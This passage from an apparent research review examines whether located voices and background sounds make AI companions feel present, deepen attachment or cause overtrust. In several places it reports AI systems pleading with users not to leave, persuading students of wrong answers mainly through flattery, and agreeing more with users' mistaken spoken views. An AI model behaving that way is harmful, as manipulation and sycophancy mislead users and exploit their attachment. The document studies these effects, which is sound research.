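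These sounds suggest that the agent is in a different place from the user. LiveKit describes one of its clips as an operator typing close to their own microphone, which is what a caller would hear from a call centre. A companion with café noise behind it may seem more human without seeming nearer. Companies' use of these clips therefore shows that they see value in incidental sound, but not that they have found a way to create co-presence.

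### From three minutes to several months

The participants in the 2026 experiment spent only 12 minutes with the agent, and many had barely used voice agents before, so their response may have been partly surprise. Over time, users in one study cooled towards the chatbot Mitsuku, while users in another came to trust a smartphone agent. These two studies give reason to doubt that first impressions last, but neither used a located voice, so they are weaker evidence of how responses to one would change.

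Users' sense of where a voice comes from should last longer than their feeling of company. After a hundred evenings, a voice placed to the user's left will still reach the left ear first, so the user will still hear it on that side. Whether it still feels like someone is sitting there may depend on how good the conversation is.

Repetition is another problem for Foley. At the experiment's rate of about one activity every 26 seconds, a user who talked to the agent for half an hour a day would hear about 2,000 activities a month, including each of the seven nearly 300 times. Sounds that are convincing at first may become recognizable as recordings. LiveKit's software can choose at random from several clips to reduce repetition, but a handful of clips would still repeat often at this rate.

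A sound can still affect people after they stop noticing it. People who live with someone, for example, may notice the noises from the next room only when the noises stop. To test for this, researchers could give a group of users a companion with located sound for two months, then remove the cues for a randomly chosen half. Those users' sense of co-presence should hardly change if the effect had faded, but they should feel that something was missing if they had only grown used to the sound.

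Companies are well placed to collect such evidence, but OpenAI's published results on its new voice cover only first impressions. In its tests, people strongly preferred the new model to the old one after conversations of five to ten minutes. The company says it is also starting to measure emotional reliance over longer periods. This could show how people's responses change with use, but not what giving the voice a location in space would add.

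Home users can also turn a feature off. The experiment averaged the responses of people who liked the sounds and people who found them rude, whereas at home mainly the first group would keep the sounds on. Foley could then have a small average effect across everyone offered it, while those who left it on could feel a good deal of co-presence and mind the noises less than the participants did.

### Emotional talk and lonely users

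The experiment avoided upsetting topics, but people also turn to companions when they are upset. Someone describing a bereavement would probably mind the sound of stapling more than someone describing a favourite television programme, so Foley is likely to do more harm in serious conversations. The effect of spatialization is harder to predict, since a voice that seems to come from the next chair could be comforting or intrusive.

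In 2022, Kelly Merrill, Jihyun Kim and Chad Collins tested whether a voice companion needs a body to seem useful to lonely people. They showed 106 people edited clips from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a lonely woman named Martha talks to an AI companion named Ash. Ash was a disembodied voice in one group's clips and a very human-like robot in the other's. Participants rated how present and warm Ash seemed, and whether such a companion would help lonely people.

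Advanced Science News' *People prefer voice companions to human-like robots* (2022) has a stronger headline than its account supports. Viewers who felt the voice was more present were more likely to recommend it for lonely people, but there was no such association among those who saw the robot. This difference does not by itself mean that people preferred the voice. Merrill suggested that the robot was unsettling because it was almost human, but participants did not have to explain their answers.

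The study suggests that a companion can seem present and useful without a visible body. It provides little evidence about living with one, because the participants watched a scripted relationship and judged what would help other people. The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found that people expect less warmth from an agent they imagine than they report after a live interaction. Merrill and colleagues also did not vary the location of the voice, so viewers may have felt that Ash was present because of the acting or the story.

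### The user's own room

People know the sound of their own kitchen drawer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this familiarity could strengthen the link between a sound and its place. It could also make mistakes more obvious, since a recording of a generic drawer sounds wrong to someone who opens the real one every morning. In the experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by recording sounds to suit the room and showing participants around beforehand. A commercial product would have to work without either step.

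Homes are also noisier than laboratories, and the people and objects in them move. A television or a washing machine could cover quiet Foley. If a flatmate sat down in the companion's chair, a system without an up-to-date map would make the voice seem to come from where the flatmate was sitting. These conditions probably weaken the effect. However, a home has other rooms, and if the companion seems to be in the kitchen while the user is in the living room, the user doesn't see an empty chair where the companion should be. Cheng and colleagues likewise recommend placing Foley outside the user's direct view. Heller told Spice that in their own experiment the sounds affected participants in a way "consistent with another human being there", despite what they could see.

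Many users will be doing something else, such as housework, while they talk. Housework probably weakens the effect of spatialization, because it leaves less attention for working out where a sound comes from and involves walking around, which head tracking alone cannot handle. It probably also makes Foley of the companion's own activity seem less rude, since the user is busy too.

Voice assistants can also cause difficulty by replying when nobody is addressing them. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, analysed recordings from real homes of people using an earlier ChatGPT voice mode while playing cards or reading the newspaper. That version appeared to treat a silence after any speech as its cue to reply, so a remark to another player could set it off, and people had to manage what they said around it. Such an agent is hard to forget because it is a nuisance, and adding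 environmental sounds such as footsteps would not have made it better company. The current model's ability to stay quiet removes some of this problem.

It also allows better-timed Foley. A system that decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or listen could stop the typing sound when the user begins a sentence. Better timing should reduce the loss of attention, but it could also reduce co-presence if it leaves very few sounds, and nobody has measured this trade-off.

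### Real speakers, silent companions and callers' backgrounds

A smart speaker's voice comes from a real location, so its owner could agree with "I was often aware of the agent in the room" just because the device is on the shelf. To test whether location adds more than this, researchers could hide the speaker inside an armchair for some participants and leave it in view for others. If only the hidden speaker felt like company, location would matter mainly when it let people imagine a body.

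Another possibility is to give the voice to a familiar object. In *Talking Spell*, Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) built a wearable system that uses a camera to recognise everyday objects and gives them voices and personalities. They argue that existing companions require people to bond with unfamiliar hardware, when they could be talking to a stuffed toy they already love. A voice that seemed to come from the toy would at least have a visible source. However, their study had only 12 participants, and a talking toy gives the agent a different body from the invisible person suggested by footsteps.

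A companion could also make quiet sounds while nobody is talking, such as turning a page every few minutes. This should avoid the main complaint about Foley, since there is no conversation to ignore. But without a voice to identify the source, a user might mistake the sound for a neighbour or an intruder. Keeping a live session open for four hours would also cost $12 for the voice model alone at OpenAI's price, if OpenAI charges for silence. Playing stored recordings on the user's phone would cost almost nothing. The experiment included only conversations, so it offers no direct evidence about companionship without talking.

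The same typing sound can suggest either a companion at the user's table or a caller at a desk elsewhere. Two participants in the 2026 experiment heard it as a caller's background, even after exploring the room and handling its objects. A customer using ordinary earphones without that introduction would be more likely to hear a caller. This is a problem for Lindlbauer's conjecture that generic sounds would be enough. The experiment did not test that conjecture, because even the unlocated sounds matched objects that participants had just handled. Researchers could test it fairly by playing a commercial typing loop to people in their own homes and asking them where the typist was.

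## Whether presence deepens attachment

The fourth premise, that presence deepens attachment, needs its own evidence, because a user could hear a companion in the room every evening for months without becoming attached to it. Nobody seems to have tested whether users become more attached to a companion when its voice comes from a particular place, and no trial of voice companions published in 2026 seems to have measured attachment. The nearest evidence comes from three randomised studies that followed chatbot users for three or four weeks. They varied how the chatbot communicated, how friendly it was, or whether people had a chatbot at all, but none varied where its voice came from.

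### What counts as attachment

Attachment theory first described the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. Its central claim is that stress or discomfort activates an innate drive to seek out someone who seems reliable or protective. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that people also form such bonds with AI companions, and looks for four established markers of attachment. Much of the evidence comes from users of Replika, a popular companion app.

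| Marker | What it means | Evidence among companion users |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Wanting to stay near the figure, physically or psychologically | In interviews with 14 Replika users, people described talking to it daily, and some kept the app open while they worked |
| Separation distress | Sadness, grief or longing when the figure is absent or lost | Replika users' posts became sadder after the company removed erotic role-play |
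| Safe haven | Turning to the figure for comfort | In a survey of 1,060 US teenagers, 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support |
| Secure base | Drawing enough confidence from the figure to explore and act independently | Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students without one |

Some of this behaviour has simpler explanations. People also leave the radio on while they work, and students might feel more connected after six weeks of any supportive programme. De Freitas calls the evidence for the secure base the most tentative of the four.

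Surveys that compare companions with other things people value are more convincing. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. They did not expect its loss to disappoint them noticeably more than the loss of other technology, which suggests grief and not just annoyance at losing a good product. But these were active users who had chosen a companion app, and they were only predicting how they would feel about losing it.

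Attachment differs from liking, because someone can enjoy talking to a companion without turning to it after bad news. It also differs from habit. People who do a crossword every morning may feel restless without it, but they don't look to it for comfort.

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the one-sided, "parasocial" bonds people form with television presenters and other media figures. As Borges and Gill (2026) explain in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Horton and Wohl distinguished a feeling of contact during a programme from a relationship that lasts between programmes. Attachment to an AI companion is closer to the lasting relationship, but the companion also replies to its user, unlike a television presenter.

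Reliance on a companion becomes emotional dependence when it harms the user or takes the place of other people in their life. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) lists attachment among the harms companion users experience, but counts it separately from dependency. Attachment need not be harmful. A widower might talk to a companion every evening, miss it when the app is down, and still see his friends as often as before. Another user might feel little affection for a companion but be unable to calm down without it.

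### How sound might build a bond

The argument that sound deepens attachment has three steps: sound increases co-presence, co-presence makes the agent seem more available and responsive, and people become attached to an agent that seems available and responsive.

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the claim that sound leads to co-presence, at least over 12 minutes. The claim that responsiveness leads to attachment has theoretical support. According to attachment theory, as summarised in *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), people become attached to a partner they perceive as safe and reliable.

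The link from presence to attachment is much weaker. A phone app is already available at any hour, so making its voice seem to come from a chair would not make it more available, though it might remind the user that it is there. Seeming to be in the room does not make an agent responsive either, and attachment depends more on responsiveness than on sharing a room. Foley sound effects raised co-presence but made the agent seem less attentive.

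A companion that sounds close by but often busy might cause some users to lose interest and others to cling to it more. De Freitas notes that when attachment figures respond inconsistently, people can become anxious about the relationship and seek more reassurance. Spatialization without Foley avoids making the agent sound busy, but it did not detectably raise perceived attention, so it is unclear how it would make the agent seem more responsive.

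De Freitas lists seven features of companions that should strengthen users' bonds with them: companions reply, seem to empathise, are always available, seem to have an inner life, validate the user's feelings, seem not to judge, and can appear to need care. Being in the same place as the user is not on the list. De Freitas calls companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine all seven features, but the list is a theoretical classification, and no experiment has shown that the features' effects add up. A related proposal is that companions may also exploit people's urge to look after others. Researchers have yet to test its predictions, although there is evidence that pleading with users not to leave keeps them talking.

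Presence could strengthen some of these features and weaken others. Footsteps might suggest an inner life, but they might also make the agent seem more like a person who could judge the user. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human or an AI. Participants expected humans to be more supportive than AI, by 0.43 standard deviations, but also more judgmental, by 0.71. A companion that felt like another person in the room might lose some of its advantage as a confidant.

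Effects also tend to shrink with each step in a causal chain. Suppose, using invented figures, that sound raises co-presence by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of co-presence raises perceived responsiveness by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of responsiveness raises attachment by 0.3. If sound affects attachment only through these steps, it raises attachment by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.045 standard deviations. A noticeable change in presence could therefore have an effect on attachment that most studies would miss.

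### Four weeks of text and voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to testing voice. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. The researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

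If adding a voice made no detectable difference, giving that voice a location seems unlikely to make a large one. But the trial could have missed small effects. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Participants were also told to talk for only about five minutes a day, and the trial measured emotional dependence, which is not the same as attachment.

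Earlier accounts of the trial reported that text users disclosed more about themselves and, with time spent held constant, did worse than voice users. The revised results do not support a general advantage for voice. Holding time constant is also risky, because the mode can affect how long people talk. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) explains that adjusting for something that happens after people receive their treatment can destroy the comparability that randomisation provided.

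For example, suppose voice is so convenient that even people who aren't lonely talk for 20 minutes a day, while only lonely people will type for that long. Among participants who spent 20 minutes a day, text users would be lonelier than voice users, even if neither mode had affected anyone's loneliness.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Lonely or dependent people may have more reason to talk, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them. Participants who trusted the chatbot more and felt more social attraction to it also tended to depend on it more. Foley reduced social attraction in the 2026 experiment, so if attraction causes dependence, that kind of Foley might reduce dependence.

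Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues. Daily conversations shifted this preference from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Preferring an AI for personal conversations is a step towards using one as a safe haven, but it is not yet attachment. A companion's voice may therefore matter less than what people discuss with it.

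### Wanting more while liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that design affects attachment. It used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Adding the vector made Meta's Llama-3.1-70B more inclined to seek a relationship, with more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. In the study, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions, from -1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

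The warm versions increased separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale compared with the cold versions. They also made participants feel better understood, by 10.3 points. The effects on reliance and self-disclosure were smaller, at 2.7 and 2.5 points.

The warm versions became less appealing over time, and their advantage in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, mainly because it increased in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. In 23% of participants, distress at parting grew while liking declined, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The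 pattern is a change in ratings and does not show that the chatbot harmed anyone.

These results only partly support the idea that responsiveness builds attachment. The warm versions made people feel better understood and sadder to leave, as the theory predicts. But over the month, participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, while their sadness about leaving grew. They may have formed a bond early and kept it after the conversations became less rewarding. They may also have disliked losing a routine.

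At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and were offered the same choice a month later. Their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. Politeness or curiosity could therefore explain much of the 44%, although people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

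Saying goodbye is also an ambiguous sign of affection. People said goodbye to the coldest version so often that, on average, goodbye rates did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards. Still, participants who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than those who did not (65.6 points versus 35.9).

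Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around +0.5, and was lower with the warmest version. The study did not vary voice or presence, but one behaviour it did vary was claiming lived experience, and sounds can imply something similar. For example, the sound of an agent pouring a glass of water implies that it has a body. If people respond to such sounds as they did to warmth, a few might deepen attachment and too many might put users off. This would fit the comments of participants in the 2026 experiment who wanted fewer noises.

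### Three weeks with Replika

Presence might affect attachment by encouraging anthropomorphism. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, measured anthropomorphism repeatedly in the same people. They assigned 183 people either to text with Replika or to play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships.

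Within the Replika group, people who wanted more social contact at the start anthropomorphised the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a greater impact on their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano tested whether anthropomorphism linked the desire for contact to the reported impact. The path from desire for contact to anthropomorphism was 0.54, and the path from anthropomorphism to reported impact was 0.30. Their product, the indirect effect, was 0.16, more than half of the total association of 0.29.

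This does not show that anthropomorphism caused the impact, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not how human it seemed or how much company people wanted. People who anthropomorphised the word games more also reported a greater effect on their social lives (path coefficient 0.31, almost the same as for Replika). Some participants may have given high ratings to everything. The study also measured perceived social impact rather than attachment, so it offers little support for the idea that a more human-seeming companion creates a stronger bond.

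De Freitas reports that in the follow-up a month later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which illustrates the difference between attachment and habit.

### Company and loneliness

A sense of presence may be worth having even if it leads to attachment. In experiments that De Freitas and colleagues published in 2024, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The benefit recurred through a week of daily use but did not build up. People seemed to benefit mainly because they felt heard. Feeling heard depends on the companion seeming attentive, so spatial voice would help only if it did not make the companion seem distracted.

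Another person may still be better company than a chatbot. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student or writing short journal entries. Texting the chatbot did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting another student, although the chatbot followed principles from research on relationships. De Freitas objects that the pairs of students had met briefly in person beforehand. A student who texts a peer may also gain a friend on campus.

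The longer studies suggest that relief is brief. The warm chatbots in the steering-vector trial improved people's mood after conversations, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. Some users may still benefit a great deal. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have recovered anyway.

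Whether attachment harms someone depends partly on what it replaces. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less interaction with people, which in turn predicts lower well-being. A housebound user with few visitors has less human contact to lose, and might value the sound of someone in the next room even without conversation. None of the loneliness studies tested this kind of sound.

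### Whether knowing that it is a machine protects users

People can become attached to something they know is a machine. Since 2015, Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services for broken AIBO robot dogs. According to Hamada and Gu, the head priest of one temple had performed rites for nearly 900 of them by late 2024. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found people in online discussions whose conversations with an AI mattered to them emotionally, even though they knew it was artificial.

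People who build an AI agent can still feel attached to it. Borges built a personalised agent called Liv, gave it a phone number and added it to group chats with friends. In the resulting paper, Borges writes, "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. The evidence is Borges's own account and 12 interviews, so it shows that people can have such feelings despite knowing that an agent is a tool, but not how often this happens.

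Borges and Gill also argue that an agent seems like someone mainly because of its place in the user's life, such as having a phone number and persisting between conversations, and less because of cues in the conversation itself. If so, whether a companion remembers last week might matter more for attachment than where its voice seems to come from in the room. A located voice is hard to classify under this distinction because it is a cue in the conversation that also gives the agent a place in the user's home.

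Knowing whether they are talking to a human or an AI affects how people judge support. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, randomly assigned them to one or the other, and told them which it was. After five minutes of texting, the AI's support received higher ratings than the human's only among people who had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

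After four weeks with the warm chatbots, participants in the steering-vector trial were also more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. Reminders that the companion is a machine may therefore be less effective after weeks of use, and sounds of a body in the room could weaken them further.

### The missing experiment

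To find out whether sound deepens attachment, researchers would need to assign the cues at random and follow people for at least a month. They could reuse the four combinations of voice and Foley that Cheng and colleagues tested, but have the spatial voice always come from the same chair. With about 880 people, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for each cue, assuming that 11% drop out, as in the steering-vector trial. Detecting an effect as small as 0.045 standard deviations would take more than 15,000 people.

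The researchers could use an existing companion instead of building their own. Hamada and Gu's software captures the audio from a commercial voice service and uses it to animate an avatar, without changing the service. A similar program could presumably make the captured voice seem to come from a particular place. If people spoke differently to an agent that seemed to be beside them, the agent would reply differently, and the results would reflect these changes in the conversation as well as the sound.

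Participants should not already have an AI companion, or each group should contain the same share of people who do. Hwang and colleagues had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week, and by the third week the users' views of it had begun to resemble their views of their own companions. Existing bonds could therefore hide the effects of a new voice.

Attachment needs measures that liking and habit would not satisfy:

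- For closeness, researchers could record how often people open the app without a reminder.
- For the safe haven, a daily diary could ask whom participants turned to first after something upsetting.
- For the secure base, participants could list things they have been putting off and report which they attempt.
- For separation distress, the researchers could suspend access for three days and ask whether people missed the companion itself or just something to do.

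Studies should measure emotional dependence, loneliness and contact with other people on separate scales. Weekly ratings of co-presence and perceived attention would show whether either changed before attachment did. The analysis should treat the time people chose to spend with the companion as an outcome rather than hold it constant.

To separate the effect of a nearby voice from the effect of conversation, another group could hear an audiobook from the same chair. If the audiobook relieved loneliness as much as the located companion did, much of the comfort would come from hearing a voice nearby. If people missed the companion when it was gone but didn't miss the audiobook, the bond would depend on something the audiobook lacks, most likely the companion's replies.

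## Whether presence leads people to trust the agent too much

The fifth premise is that presence leads to overtrust. The 2026 experiment on located voices cannot settle this, because it measured trust with only one item, which was part of a likeability score. The remaining evidence comes from studies of other human-like cues, such as a friendly manner or a natural voice, and none of them varied where the voice came from.

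### Trust in competence and trust in motives

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, describe trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour. They distinguish the trust people feel from how trustworthy the system is, and argue that fluent language and apparent empathy can lead people to trust a system that isn't trustworthy. People overtrust a system when they trust it more than its reliability and the interests it serves warrant.

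Users may trust both a companion's competence (that its answers are right) and its motives (that it is on their side). A companion that confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine invites too much trust in its competence. One that accurately describes its operator's paid subscription but leaves out a cheaper rival invites too much trust in its motives, and counting its factual errors would not reveal this. Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose goals the deploying organisation sets.

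When advice turns out to be wrong, people find it hard to tell whether they misplaced their trust in the adviser's competence or in its honesty. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for particular answers. In the first experiment, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations with some students. Afterwards, these students rated honest error and deliberate misleading as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

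### Counting the wrong answers people accept

Overreliance is the behaviour that shows overtrust, and it is measured by how often people accept the system's output when it is wrong. Suppose a listener asks an agent 100 questions and it answers 80 correctly. The table uses invented figures to compare a plain voice with one that seems to be in the room.

| | Plain voice | Present-seeming voice |
|---|---|---|
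| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All answers accepted, out of 100 | 82 | 92 |
| Overreliance | 30% | 70% |

With the voice that seems present, the listener accepts only ten more answers than with the plain voice, but eight of those ten are wrong. Overreliance, which means accepting wrong answers, therefore rises from 6 in 20 to 14 in 20. Underreliance, which means rejecting right answers, hardly changes, from 4 in 80 to 2 in 80. The listener judges 90 answers correctly with the plain voice, accepting 76 right ones and rejecting 14 wrong ones, but only 84 with the voice that seems present.

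A trust questionnaire would not capture most of this. The listener might report slightly more trust in the second voice, which could look reasonable for an agent that is right four times out of five. A single rating covers the whole conversation and cannot show which answers the listener should have doubted. Overall acceptance has the same weakness. A listener who accepted all 80 right answers and only 2 wrong ones would also score 82, but their overreliance would be just 10%.

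The trust people report can also differ from how they act. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but whether they took its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a change in presentation that raised acceptance of both good and bad AI advice. The change, which did not involve speech, broke the advice down by the kind of data behind it and was meant to help people notice when to be sceptical. Participants followed correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but corrected wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%).

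### A friendly manner

The best evidence that a human-like cue increases overreliance comes from a study of warmth. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, and others used a warm one that gave the same information but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could check the answers elsewhere.

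The estimates from Yazan and colleagues imply that warmth multiplied the odds of participants agreeing with the chatbot by about 2.1 when it was wrong (p = 0.030) and 1.9 when it was right (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the two estimates are too close to show that warmth affected wrong answers differently. It seems more likely that warmth made people readier to agree in general.

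Even a general readiness to agree raises acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones, because people already accept most of the right ones. In the invented example, people accept 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from the plain voice. Doubling the odds of acceptance would raise those rates to 97% and 46%.

Warmth did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. It also did not significantly affect whether they checked ordinary websites, which depended mostly on the person. Some 82 participants checked for all six questions and 63 for none, and those who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check.

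An earlier survey by the same researchers, *Personality over Precision* (2025), suggests that some people would knowingly accept errors in exchange for a human-like manner. It compared 113 Americans who used both ChatGPT and Google for search every day with 60 who used only Google daily. On a five-point scale, the daily ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy (4.30 against 3.47) and more human-like (3.97 against 3.03). They were also more willing to prefer it for being human-like "despite incorrect or misleading information" (3.52 against 2.72).

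The survey cannot show that human-likeness caused the trust, because people who like ChatGPT may use it more and rate it highly on everything. Daily users were just as willing to tolerate errors for ease of use (3.54) as for human-likeness, so human-likeness may have had no particular effect. The survey also measured what people said they would tolerate and did not test whether they accepted wrong answers.

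### A human voice

Changing an agent's voice has had less effect on trust than changing its manner. In *Talking body* (2024), Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues analysed responses from 785 people who each watched a three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a speaker or a humanoid robot, with one of four voices ranging from basic text-to-speech to a recorded human. The more natural voices made Otto seem more human and more likeable, but neither voice nor body significantly affected trust in the main analysis. However, Otto always completed the task without mistakes, so viewers had little reason to distrust any version.

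In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024) varied how human the agent sounded and how helpful it was. They found that the voice had no significant effect on perceived trustworthiness or the team's performance, but the agent's helpfulness affected both.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to choose a diagnosis for each of eight medical cases, listen to a spoken recommendation and then decide again. Half of the recommendations were in a human-like voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and the rest were in a flat synthetic voice. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent.

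Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them, and the type of voice made no detectable difference. This is evidence that a voice can seem more trustworthy without having more influence. But the estimate for changed diagnoses is imprecise, and participants found both voices fairly artificial. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also did not score whether diagnoses were correct, so they could not measure overreliance.

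Other experiments suggest sounding human can make an agent less influential. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions and could change their answers after seeing an AI's. The more human they found the agent, the less often they did so. In the second, a voice agent gave advice on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges. People again preferred the human-like agent but followed the robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people.

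The other two experiments support that conclusion less. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, people became less cooperative over time with the human-like agent but not with the robotic one. That looks more like retaliation than a refusal to take advice. In a simulated self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either type of agent. The university nevertheless concludes that "robotic beats relatable" when safety depends on compliance. Following an agent's advice more is safer only if the advice is right, and the university's account does not separate good advice from bad.

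### Whether listeners notice mistakes

Listeners can't look back at an earlier sentence as readers can, so they have more trouble comparing a figure with a contradictory one given earlier. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, tested whether this makes errors easier to miss. Across two experiments, 1,222 participants received the same information as an encyclopaedia page, a chatbot reply that appeared as if being typed, or speech from a voice assistant. Half of the passages contained errors, some of which participants could catch without specialist knowledge, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to go unnoticed.

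Participants rated accurate passages as more credible than inaccurate ones, but the gap was smaller for speech than for the encyclopaedia page in both experiments. It was also smaller for speech than for the typed chatbot in the first experiment, but the second detected no such difference. Participants found speech harder to follow than text, although they reported about the same mental effort for both. Anderl and colleagues excluded people who looked up the facts, so the results only cover how well people notice errors unaided. Checking a spoken answer afterwards may be harder still, since the listener has to remember the claim and has no link to follow.

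Participants rated encyclopaedias as the most trustworthy source in general, yet they found specific passages more credible when an agent presented them. A questionnaire about trust in AI would therefore have made them seem cautious.

Social presence might explain part of the effect. Both agents scored higher on it than the encyclopaedia, and participants who felt more presence also found the information more credible. But Anderl and colleagues did not vary presence separately, so this is only a correlation. In the first experiment, the typed chatbot scored slightly higher on presence than the voice agent (3.72 against 3.41 on a seven-point scale), so presence cannot explain why speech did worse than typed replies there. A more likely reason is that speech is harder to go back over than text.

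A conversational format may make people less skeptical, even in writing. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports that people found false health information more credible when it was presented as a conversation with a language model than as an article. Forum discussions had a similar effect, so the cause may be the conversational format rather than anything specific to AI.

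People can learn to doubt an unreliable agent only if they find out when it was wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who saw the correct answer after each conversation later accepted a consistently accurate chatbot's advice 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one's 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they were no less likely to accept advice from the wrong chatbot (48%) than from the accurate one (38%). Companion users rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them whether the agent was right about, for example, why a sister sounded cold on the phone.

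An agent's good record can also make its next error more dangerous. In the first experiment, the chatbot was correct in four conversations, then argued for a false answer with 24 students and persuaded 96% of them. The students had felt unsure about these questions, and the researchers had told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary assistant would probably mislead fewer people. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

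Speaking to an agent may also make its answers worse. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) reports that AI models that process audio are more likely to agree with a user's mistaken view when the user speaks than when the user types. An agent's agreement can make users more confident in a belief without changing their decisions. In the diagnosis experiment, agreement raised participants' confidence by almost one point on a seven-point scale. To measure this effect, researchers would need to record what people believed, and how firmly, before they heard the agent.

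### Why the results point in different directions

Human-like cues seem to have separate effects on how much people like an agent, how often they follow its suggestions and how well they spot its errors. A natural voice can make an agent more likeable without making people follow its suggestions more often. It can even make them do so less often, if they come to see the agent as someone they can argue with rather than an objective machine. People can also miss more errors while reporting less trust, as they did with the voice assistant.

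How much people trust an agent also depends on the situation. In the trivia experiment, people already had an answer and had to decide whether to change it. People using the warm chatbot often had to choose between conflicting sources, so its manner may have influenced them more. A companion's user could be in both positions in one evening, first defending an opinion about a film and then asking about pensions, which they know little about.

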